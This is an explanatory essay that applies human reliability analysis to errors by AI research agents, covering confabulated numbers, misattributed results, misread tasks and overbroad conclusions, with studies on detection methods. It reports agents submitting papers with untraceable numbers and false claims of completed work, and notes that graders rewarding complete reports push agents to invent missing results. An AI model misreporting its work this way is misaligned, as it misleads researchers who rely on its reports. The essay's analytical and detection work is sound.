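# Human reliability analysis and the errors of language-model agents

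## What human reliability analysis does and how it classifies errors

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating the probability that people fail at a task in a technical system. It developed in nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power, and analysts have since applied it to air traffic control, the oil industry and car safety. The analyst divides a job into small actions, works out how each one could go wrong, gives each possible error a probability, and combines the probabilities into an estimate for the whole job.

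An AI research agent, meaning a language model with tools that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps, also performs a long series of small actions, and a fault in one of them can spoil the result. Someone who relies on the agent's report needs to know roughly how likely it is to contain an error that nobody caught. HRA has a worked-out procedure for making such estimates, but it rests on assumptions about how people err that may not hold for a language model.

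### Why risk analysts needed error probabilities for people

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They trace the sequences of events that could end in damage and calculate the probability of each sequence from the probabilities of its parts. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes each point in such a sequence as having two outcomes, success or failure. Analysts can usually get the failure probability for a pump or valve from engineering knowledge, but when the point is an operator's action, they need the probability that the operator fails.

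Leaving out the probability of human error distorts the estimate of risk. Suppose emergency cooling works only if a pump starts and an operator opens a valve, and that the pump fails 1 time in 1,000 and the operator 1 time in 100. Cooling then fails about 11 times in 1,000, but an analyst who ignored the operator would report 1 in 1,000. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, complained that many safety studies still omitted human error or made unrealistic assumptions about it. According to French, of Manchester Business School, HRA at first treated people like any other component that could fail. Analysts traced the consequences through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that bring a system down.

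The unit of the method is the human error probability (HEP), which Swain and Guttmann define as a fraction:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

If operators misread a meter 3 times in 1,000 readings (illustrative figures), the human error probability (HEP) for misreading it is 0.003. The denominator is the number of attempts, so the HEP is a probability per attempt, not per hour. Swain and Guttmann earlier used the term "human error rate" but dropped it because some readers took any rate to involve time. Boring puts typical HEPs for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

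The numerator depends on what counts as an error. The handbook defines an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and the term doesn't imply blame. An operator who answers an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 seconds the next has made no error if the plant can tolerate both times. An error also doesn't have to cause harm. When a cup of coffee spills on the floor but misses the control board, Swain and Guttmann call the spill a "no-cost error" and recommend treating it as a warning, since only luck prevented harm.

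### From weapons assembly to the 1983 handbook

The oldest formal method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain, of Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico, presented an early version at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962, and a Sandia monograph followed in 1963. According to Boring, Swain and colleagues collected human performance data in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank through the rest of the decade, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. In 1969 Swain met Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and they discussed whether THERP could be used in nuclear power.

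The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) put the idea into practice, with Swain and Guttmann as its human reliability analysts. The study printed only summaries of their work, and they wrote a handbook partly because readers had trouble seeing where the error probabilities came from. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) reported two years of work on the handbook, which would expand the WASH-1400 analyses. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the accident led to demand for better estimates of risk. Swain and Guttmann released a draft of the handbook for comment in October 1980 and the final version in August 1983.

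The draft calls the state of the art "barely beyond its infancy" and says that most of its human error probabilities are extrapolated from related tasks or based on its authors' judgment, because hardly anyone had measured errors in working plants. Rasmussen compared such a book to a surgical manual for a ship's captain, which is useful for a good deal, though some operations need a surgeon. Decades later, Swain was still disappointed that others had not gathered harder data. He told Boring, "I was not Moses coming down from a mountain", meaning that the tables were always open to revision.

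The field has nevertheless kept most of THERP's structure. Boring cites a 2009 review that identified 39 HRA methods, and regards all those developed after THERP as refinements of it or attempts to fix its shortcomings.

### The steps of an analysis

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion to the handbook, lists twelve activities, from a first visit to the plant to the handover of results. The core of the work consists of eight steps.

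1. Define the failure. Engineers on the risk assessment team decide what counts as success and failure for the system, and identify the events in which people play a part.
2. Break down the task. The human reliability analyst talks or walks through the procedure and divides it into separate actions.
3. Classify the errors that could occur at each action.
4. Assign a base rate, the error probability for that type of task before any adjustment. It comes from the handbook's tables, from expert judgment or from better data if the analyst can find any.
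5. Adjust for conditions. A performance shaping factor, such as time pressure or a badly written procedure, raises or lowers the probability.
6. Model dependence, the degree to which failure at one action makes failure at another more likely.
7. Credit recovery, the chance that somebody detects and corrects the error before it does harm.
8. Combine the results, usually with an event tree, a branching diagram of successes and failures.

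Bell and Swain calculate a combined probability before they account for recovery, then revise it. The order is not very important, because they expect the analyst to repeat the steps several times as new information arrives. They also recommend a sensitivity analysis, where the case warrants it, to measure how much the result changes when an uncertain estimate changes.

Beginners in human reliability analysis tend to underestimate error probabilities. Swain and Guttmann single out two mistakes that cause this: ignoring how operators, supervisors and equipment influence one another, and assuming that people will always follow their instructions.

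### Errors as an observer records them

The third step, classification, needs a scheme, and THERP sorts errors by what somebody watching the operator could write down. The 1980 draft has five categories, each of which is easy to picture in a control room:

- Error of omission: the operator leaves out a step, for instance by never starting a pump that the procedure calls for.
- Error of commission: the operator performs a step incorrectly, for instance by using the wrong one of two neighboring controls with similar labels.
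- Extraneous act: the operator does something that has no place in the task, such as sitting on the edge of the control panel and shutting down the reactor by accident.
- Sequential error: the operator starts a pump before opening the valve that feeds it.
- Time error: the operator acts too early, or responds to an alarm after the allotted time has run out.

Strictly speaking, extraneous acts and errors of sequence and timing are all errors of commission, but the draft lists them separately because their causes often differ. Choosing the wrong control and turning the right control too far are also errors of commission, because the operator performs the step but does it incorrectly.

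An accident model needs little more than this. The flow of cooling water depends on the valve's position, whatever the operator intended, and an analyst can count omissions and commissions in plant records without guessing at anyone's thoughts. Swain and Guttmann call extraneous acts the weak link in the method, because nobody can anticipate every harmful extra thing a person might do. The analyst can only pick out the most dangerous ones, and often has to accept a very broad range of probabilities for them. Such acts are even harder to anticipate with a language model, which can write any sentence.

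### Errors as failures of intention

Psychologists wanted to know why operators left out steps. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, objected that Swain's analysis of power-plant errors deliberately avoided theory. Its list of categories ran to several pages, described errors without predicting them, and did not transfer readily to other settings. Norman proposed dividing errors into mistakes, which occur in forming an intention, and slips, which occur in carrying it out.

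Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, tested the idea on roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection. In many slips, a strong habit displaced the intended action. In Norman's example, a driver plans to stop at the fish store on the way home, but the two routes are almost identical, so the driver misses the turning and arrives home without the fish. Norman also counted forgotten steps as slips. James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* made the scheme widely known and added a separate category for lapses, in which a person leaves out an intended action because of a memory failure.

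In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, Reason sets out his test as a short series of questions. The first is whether the person intended to act. If not, the event was an involuntary movement, not an error. The next is whether the actions went as planned. If not, the person made a slip or a lapse. If they did but still missed their goal, the plan was probably at fault, and the error was a mistake.

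The line between slips and mistakes is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A writer may believe that a program is ready to accept text when it will treat typing as commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" at such a moment destroyed the whole manuscript. The writer has misjudged the situation before acting, which seems to fit the 1980 definition of a mistake, but Norman's 1981 paper classes the error as a slip. Careful analysts can therefore classify the same errors differently.

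Rasmussen instead classifies actions by how much conscious control they take. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, presents three levels. Skill-based behavior is almost automatic, as when a practiced operator adjusts a flow while watching a meter. Rule-based behavior is choosing an action in a familiar situation by following a rule or procedure. Knowledge-based behavior is solving a problem that no rule covers. Reason assigns slips and lapses to the skill-based level, and mistakes to both the rule-based and knowledge-based levels.

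A rule-based mistake can consist of applying a good rule in the wrong situation. At Three Mile Island, the operators turned off emergency injection pumps that had started automatically. Their instructions for other situations called for this, to avoid damaging the equipment. The operators did what they intended, but their plan was wrong. Norman uses the same episode to show how pressure from superiors shapes decisions, since the operators were more concerned about the equipment than about safety. Both explanations can be true. The standard example of a knowledge-based mistake is a crew that faces an upset not covered by any of its procedures and reasons its way to the wrong diagnosis.

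Reason's scheme also includes the violation, a deliberate departure from a rule. For example, an operator might release slightly radioactive gas from the containment building because the automatic safety systems seem too slow. THERP covers such acts too. Swain and Guttmann call them "intentional errors" and include them as long as the operator believed the act was correct, or better than the prescribed method. THERP excludes only malevolent behavior, meaning acts intended to do harm. Bell and Swain also exclude it and assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be the plant's best interests.

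### Why the two schemes do not line up

The two vocabularies only partly match. Kelly and Boring's course labels slips as errors of commission and lapses as errors of omission. Those labels fit many cases, and every lapse is an omission, but not every omission is a lapse. Reason points out that an omission can begin at any of four stages: the person never planned the action, planned it and forgot, skipped it while carrying out the sequence, or failed to notice its absence when checking progress. Errors of commission also include more than slips. An operator who uses the wrong control because of a similar label has made a slip, but the operators at Three Mile Island committed an error that was not a slip when they shut off the pumps.

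The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Suppose an operator fails to start an emergency pump. A THERP analyst would record an omission for every row of the table below, but each row calls for a different remedy.

| Why the pump stayed off | Psychological type | Repair likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| A similar daily routine, which has no such step, took over | Slip | Make the emergency sequence look and feel different from the daily one |
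| An alarm interrupted the operator, who then forgot the step | Lapse | A checklist that the operator marks after each step |
| The operator misread the state of the plant and judged the pump unnecessary | Mistake | Clearer displays, and training in diagnosis |
| The operator knew the rule and left the pump off to spare it wear | Violation | Find out what rewards the shortcut, and change it |

Training is the wrong choice for some errors. Norman recommends it where a person lacks knowledge, but it does little against absent-minded slips. Reason describes these slips as the penalty for being skilled, because an expert performs routine actions without attending to them.

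Swain and Guttmann approach repair by asking whether an error's cause lies mainly in the work situation or in the person, and they expect to find it in the situation. When maintenance staff ignore a written procedure, an analyst who asks why nearly always finds that it is awkward to use, though a manager may blame carelessness. Operators may loosen a safety setting because their managers punish every unnecessary shutdown. This question is compatible with the psychological types and often more practical, since a manager can rewrite a procedure more easily than change how people pay attention.

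The type of error also affects who is likely to catch it. Norman argues that people detect their own slips by comparing what they did with what they intended. If the intention was wrong, they find no mismatch. In one of the recorded incidents, a driver meant to ask a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead. The driver repeated the request through several rounds of confusion because the spoken word matched the one chosen. People find it even harder to notice their own mistakes, and usually learn of them from another person or an unwelcome result.

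The psychological scheme helps explain errors but doesn't include numbers. Norman refused to give percentages for the collected slips, arguing that observers record selectively and the figures would mislead. The handbook has numbers, but according to Bell and Swain, most of them concern rule-based actions, and relatively little information exists on errors of interpretation and decision-making. Analysts therefore have better data on errors in following procedures than on errors in drawing conclusions, and the conclusions are what readers of a research report care about most.

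Later HRA methods were meant to combine the two traditions. Erik Hollnagel introduced the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998 and criticized earlier methods for neglecting how operators think. Analysts use ATHEANA, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2000) published in revised form, to search systematically for errors of commission and the circumstances that provoke them. Reason also uses its term "unsafe acts". SPAR-H, from 2005, keeps THERP's approach to calculation and adds a model of how people process information. Boring warns against separating the generations of methods too sharply, because the handbook already covers thinking, context and errors of commission, and the newer methods largely expanded on those passages.

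### A research agent and its report

An AI research agent works in a loop. A person gives it a request in ordinary language. The language model writes a plan and then a command, such as one to run code or open a file. Software around the model runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. A long project can take hundreds of rounds. The agent may design an experiment, train or test another model, repair its own code, record each run and search the literature. At the end it writes a report, usually in the confident, orderly prose of a scientific paper.

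This section uses one invented example throughout. A researcher asks an agent to find out whether a certain training method makes a language model less deceptive. The agent trains one copy of a model with the method and another without it, and runs a set of tests on both. The agent then copies 40 numbers from its records into a report and draws a conclusion. A second agent reviews the report, and then the researcher reads it.

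An HRA starts by defining the failure. Here the failure is a report that reaches the researcher after the review and contains a false statement, answers a different question from the one set, or draws a conclusion that the experiments do not support. Language models are known to make all three kinds of error.

The agent may confabulate, which means producing a fluent, specific statement that has no support in its sources, its records or the world. Suppose one of the test runs crashed and left no result. The agent should leave a gap in the report, but instead it enters a deception rate of 12.4% (an illustrative figure) in the same format as the other 39 numbers, so a reader cannot tell from the page which one is unsupported.

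The agent may also misread the specification and do competent work on the wrong task. The researcher asked about deception, meaning statements that the model makes despite having reason to treat them as false. The agent might instead count all wrong answers, including those that come from honest ignorance. The report would then fail to answer the researcher's question even if all 40 numbers were measured and copied correctly.

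An unsupported generalization is a confidently stated conclusion that is broader than the evidence supports. If the method reduced deception in one small model on one set of tests, an agent that reports that the method "makes language models less deceptive" has made this error, even if it addressed the right question and its figures are accurate.

THERP's categories cover all three errors, in a sense. An observer would record the invented number and the wrong measurement as errors of commission, and the sweeping conclusion as another, or perhaps as the omission of a caveat. These labels are little help in deciding what to repair. The psychological types would help more, but applying them requires knowing what the agent intended, and it is not obvious what an intention would be in a language model or where to look for one. THERP also excludes malevolent acts, so an estimate modeled on it would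 leave out an agent that falsifies results on purpose, and that risk would need a separate analysis.

The HEP divides errors by opportunities for error, which suits some of these errors better than others. Copying 40 numbers gives 40 opportunities to copy one wrongly, and an analyst can check each against the records. The agent interprets the request perhaps once, at the start, and everything it does afterward depends on that interpretation. Confabulation has no natural denominator, because any sentence in the report could contain a confabulation, including sentences that the task never called for.

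## Recognizing confabulation and telling it from a slip or a mistake

When an operator uses the wrong control, the analyst can ask what the operator meant to do, which helps distinguish a slip (right intention) from a mistake (wrong intention). The analyst can ask a language model the same question, but its answer is more generated text and may be no better supported than the error it explains. Researchers therefore look for other evidence by repeating the question many times, examining the model's internal activity, or comparing the agent's claim with the files it left behind.

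### Two meanings of confabulation

In the broad sense, a confabulation is any unsupported statement, which many researchers call a hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices as it generates text). For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next, given identical instructions.

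Farquhar and colleagues exclude from confabulation errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods that it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors have different causes, and the researchers argue that a single label for all of them is unhelpful. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, describing confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations.

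Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, nearly reverse this usage. They sort wrong answers by whether the model ever gets the question right when its wording, the instructions or the sampling settings change. If it does, they call the error a semantic illusion, a term from a psychology experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. If no version of the question produces the right answer and the model never admits uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation, after the clinical term for the false accounts that patients may give to fill gaps in their memory.

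| Behavior when the question is repeated and reworded | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Something else | Confabulation |

A claim that a method "detects confabulations" can therefore mean opposite things. Kim and colleagues also found that researchers often fail to separate confident errors from admissions of uncertainty. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought the two should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

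The separation matters because a small change in the instructions can move many errors from one group to the other. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models on trivia questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations in their sense and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. After they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the shares became 4% and 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, going from 62% to 64%. Thus, for most of the confabulations, the model would express uncertainty at least once if the instructions allowed it. A report template with 40 boxes and no way to enter "no result" doesn't provide that option.

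The wide sense of confabulation is more useful for estimating undetected errors, because an unsupported number misleads the reader whether or not the agent would have written a different one on a second try. The narrower distinctions help afterward, in working out what went wrong.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confabulation to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text, and they show that it would produce falsehoods even if that text contained none.

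Their proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Any language model assigns a probability to each possible statement, so one can use it as a classifier by accepting statements above a certain probability and rejecting the rest. If the model does badly at this, it must also generate errors:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − calibration gap

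The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and standard pretraining tends to make it small. The ratio of valid to false statements is also small for many kinds of fact, such as a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Where the facts follow no pattern, the classifier can only guess and is wrong about half the time, so the bound puts the generation error close to 100%.

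Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in its training text. That text may mention Einstein's birthday thousands of times and another person's once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. A large share of birthdays seen once therefore suggests that many others are missing from the text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once, because the share of those birthdays is used only to estimate how many others are missing.

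The result applies to pretrained models whose probabilities are well calibrated. A model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", and developers could teach it to do so in later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of success raises the expected score.

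They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which it should answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model whose answer has probability p of being correct:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering pays. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

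The argument about grading fits a research agent better than the argument about pretraining does. When a test run crashes, nobody has measured its deception rate, so no training text could have included it. But if developers reward an agent for complete reports, and their graders seldom trace a number to its run, the agent earns more reward by making up the missing number than by leaving it out.

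A model can guess even when its internal state contains evidence that a question is unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model produced its first word, they compared the score of the most likely opening for an answer with that of the most likely opening for an abstention. The difference separated the two kinds of question well above chance, but on average it still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in earlier layers pushed toward answering, while those in later layers pushed toward abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues call this "a failure of control rather than of knowledge", and in that respect it resembles a slip.

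### Tests that stand in for asking about intention

The simplest test is to ask again. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, placing two answers together if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, ten that split five, three and two by meaning give about 1.03, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure predicted wrong answers with a score of 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.69, because two phrasings of one answer count as disagreement. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage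 into single claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample answers to those questions.

Resampling cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time. Rewording the question catches some of these errors, and Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings gave fairly stable labels. Since another rewording could still draw out the right answer, the share of questions that a model seems unable to answer is an upper limit on the true share.

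Orgad, Toker and colleagues made an influential early attempt to sort errors this way in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and found several patterns: refusing to answer, answering correctly most of the time, repeating one wrong answer, alternating between a right and a wrong answer, and giving more than ten different answers. These patterns covered 96% of one small model's errors.

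They then used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct, to choose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, including questions on which the model usually gave one wrong answer. The activations therefore carried information about the right answer that the model's usual output did not reflect. This makes a repeated wrong answer weak evidence of a false belief unless a probe also fails to find the right one.

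Orgad and colleagues studied models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that a probe trained on one kind of task transferred poorly to tasks that needed other skills. Later studies extended this work. Nguyen and colleagues identified network components involved in whether a model answers, in models of up to 35 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues showed that the type of error predicts which remedies work. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but no more than 4% of the confabulations they flagged. Probing still requires access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial agents normally lack.

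The results of these tests map roughly onto the human categories. If most samples are right, or a probe picks out the right answer, the error looks like a slip, because the knowledge was present but the output was wrong. If every sample and rewording gives the same wrong answer and a probe finds nothing better, the error looks like a mistake based on a stable false belief. An answer that changes with every sample and is never right fits neither type, because the model seems to have had no settled answer.

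Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, suggest recognizing this last group in computer code by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it refers to. The debugger could fix a loop that stops one step early, since the method is real and only a detail is wrong, but it would have to replace a software package that doesn't exist. The same test works for numbers in a report. Proofreading against the records can correct two swapped digits, but not a result from a run that never finished.

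### Real numbers from the wrong place

An agent's files provide evidence that can be checked without questioning the model. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of research agents, released with a large collection of such files. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up projects to published or recent papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and specified what a good follow-up would have to show. Nine agents attempted each project and submitted a paper with its code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra graded every submission four times against a list of criteria, including integrity criteria such as whether reported numbers trace to the logs.

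Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. Of the 21, 11 came from GPT-6-Astra, which had submitted 15, 6 from GPT-5.6-Sol and 4 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A submission failed if it missed any one criterion. Among the 114 failures, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85 and false claims of completed work in 68. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

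Commentators tended to describe these failures as fabrication. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested that description in *Beyond fabrication*, first by reanalyzing all 540 of the judge's gradings, criterion by criterion. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only about 1% of the checks for typed-in results. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

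Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 real claims:

| Label | Claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | The files give this value for the quantity described |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic |
| Not found | 6 | No entry in the files supports the value |

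Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the agent's files, reported as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this misattribution. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, and after correcting for this, they estimated that misattribution accounted for 81% of unsupported numbers. In one case, a paper credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline method had achieved. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run's result as the average of three.

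Misattribution defeats the most obvious automatic check, which is to search the files for the number. That check accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares contexts. It collects the words around a number in the paper, finds every file entry that rounds to the same value, and scores the overlap between those words and the entry's label:

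score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable according to the human labels. However, it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so an uncertified number is not necessarily wrong.

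Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognized far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. In a subset that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

The figure of four in five probably overstates misattribution. Large result files contain so many values that a false number often matches one by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last decimal place of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched some entry. A number that an agent had invented would often match too, and an annotator could then have labeled it as coming from the wrong source. In one apparent coincidence, a paper reported that a quantum method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, and the matching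 entry was a time of 1.57 seconds. Coincidence is much less likely for the score of 0.9992, which has four matching digits and measures the same quantity.

Files can also repeat an agent's own error. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then used the incomplete schedule to write a program that checked whether all the experiments had finished. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, so comparing the paper with that output would not have revealed the error. The error resembles a mistake, since every later step correctly followed the faulty schedule.

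### Whether misattribution is a selection error

In THERP, using the wrong one of two similar controls is a selection error. An agent makes a similar error when it opens a results file and copies the baseline's score instead of its own method's. The causes and remedies are also similar. Control-room designers separate look-alike controls and label them clearly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using descriptive labels in result files and having reports take their values directly from those files. They expect these changes would remove most of the misattribution they saw.

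The comparison holds only if the agent made a selection. An operator has to touch a control to turn it, but an agent can write "12.4%" without opening any file, and that value may happen to appear in one. The agent's command log can help tell these cases apart. If the agent displayed the baseline's results just before writing the number, it probably copied from the wrong place. If it never opened the matching file, the match is more likely a coincidence, and the number is closer to an invention.

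An analyst can therefore reasonably treat a misattribution with such a trail as a selection error. It resembles an operator's selection error in what the agent did and how to prevent it, but this does not show that agents select wrongly as often as operators do.

### How often current models confabulate

How often frontier models confabulate depends heavily on the situation. For research reports, the most relevant figures come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who ran the checker on 99 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions and counted the reported values it could not find in any result file. The average share of such values was 0.8% for GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 3.2% and 6.6% for the other six agents. The figure for GPT-6-Astra is based on only four submissions.

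These shares only approximate confabulation rates. Some of the missing values may come from the literature or from calculations that the agent ran but never saved, which would make the shares too high. Coincidence makes the shares too low, because an invented number that happens to match an entry isn't counted as missing. Even after the checker set aside bulk data, 72% of the altered values still matched an entry. If invented numbers match as often, only about 28% of them are counted as missing, and a measured share of 1% could correspond to a true share of about 3.5%.

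Misattributed numbers were far more common. The results from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, corrected for how they drew their sample, imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers in the hand-checked papers lacked proper support. The verdicts on whole papers are less certain. A second judge regraded 30 submissions and passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed 6, so the count of 21 out of 135 depends partly on the judge.

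Models confabulate much more often when a request has no true answer. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a package that does not exist. The models invented something in 54% of their responses, ranging from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst, and two-thirds of those inventions came with no caveat. Larger models were much better at recognizing mathematical impossibilities, but models with at least 80 billion parameters still invented details of nonexistent packages and features 61% of the time.

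The wording of a request also affects how often models invent things. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names and asked six small models about them. The models treated the invented item as real in 16% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33% when asked what it meant. Dasu and colleagues similarly found that phrasing a request as routine work instead of a question raised the rate of invention by 21 points. An empty box in a results table also implies that there is an answer to fill in.

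The analyst can thus use the number of missing results to estimate how many the agent will invent. If 2 of the 40 test runs crash and the agent fills such a gap half the time (illustrative figures), the report will contain one invented number on average, in addition to any inventions elsewhere in the text.

### Diagnosing one wrong number

Suppose the researcher doubts one of the 40 numbers, a 12.4% deception rate for the model trained with the new method. The figures in this example are illustrative. The run meant to produce this number crashed, but a search of the agent's files finds 12.4% in the results for the other model, trained without the method. A check that only looked for the number in the files would have accepted it.

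The researcher next checks the command log to see whether the agent opened that file before writing the table. The researcher then gives ten fresh copies of the agent the original records and asks each for the missing rate. The copies must not see the draft report, because they might repeat its number.

| What the ten copies answer | Closest type | Repair likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Nine report that the run crashed, one gives 12.4% | Slip | Have a program insert the numbers from the files |
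| All ten give 12.4% and cite the other model's file | Mistake | Rename the files so that each identifies its model and test |
| The copies give ten different rates, none with a source | Neither (confabulation in the narrow sense) | Allow "no result", and reject any number without a source file |

The diagnosis is only probable, because the original agent wrote the number after hundreds of rounds of work and a fresh copy starts without that history. Nine correct answers show that the model can read the records properly, but not what went wrong in the original run. Ten identical wrong answers are more informative, because they suggest that something in the records reliably misleads the model. In that case the researcher should also distrust the review, since the same file name may have misled the reviewing agent.

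## Recognizing misread specifications and unsupported generalizations

A report can mislead even when every number in it matches the agent's files. The agent may have measured something other than what the researcher asked about, or drawn a conclusion that its measurements do not support. Checking the numbers against the files will not expose either error, so a reviewer has to compare the experiment with both the request and the conclusion.

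### Three routes to the wrong task

A specification misreading can begin with an ambiguous request. Suppose a researcher asks for a test "on the deception prompts" when the project folder holds two sets of them. The agent may pick the set that such requests usually refer to, when the researcher meant the other. This resembles a rule-based mistake, because a usually sensible choice does not fit the situation. The choice appears early in the agent's records, in the plan or the first script, and every later step is consistent with it, which makes the error hard to notice. An analyst can test for ambiguity by giving the request to several fresh copies of the agent and asking each to restate the task. If their versions differ, the wording is at least part of the cause.

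An agent can also read a constraint correctly but fail to apply it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from clues, one of which gave a range of years in which the losing player had turned professional. The agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship, found that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016, and treated the clue as satisfied, even though Zhao had won that match. This was the wrong match, and the agent never confirmed the clues about the scoring and the referee.

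When an agent drops a constraint partway through a task, the error only loosely resembles a human memory lapse, because the original request often remains in the text that the model reads at each step. In the records, the constraint appears in the request or the plan but is missing from the code or the final check.

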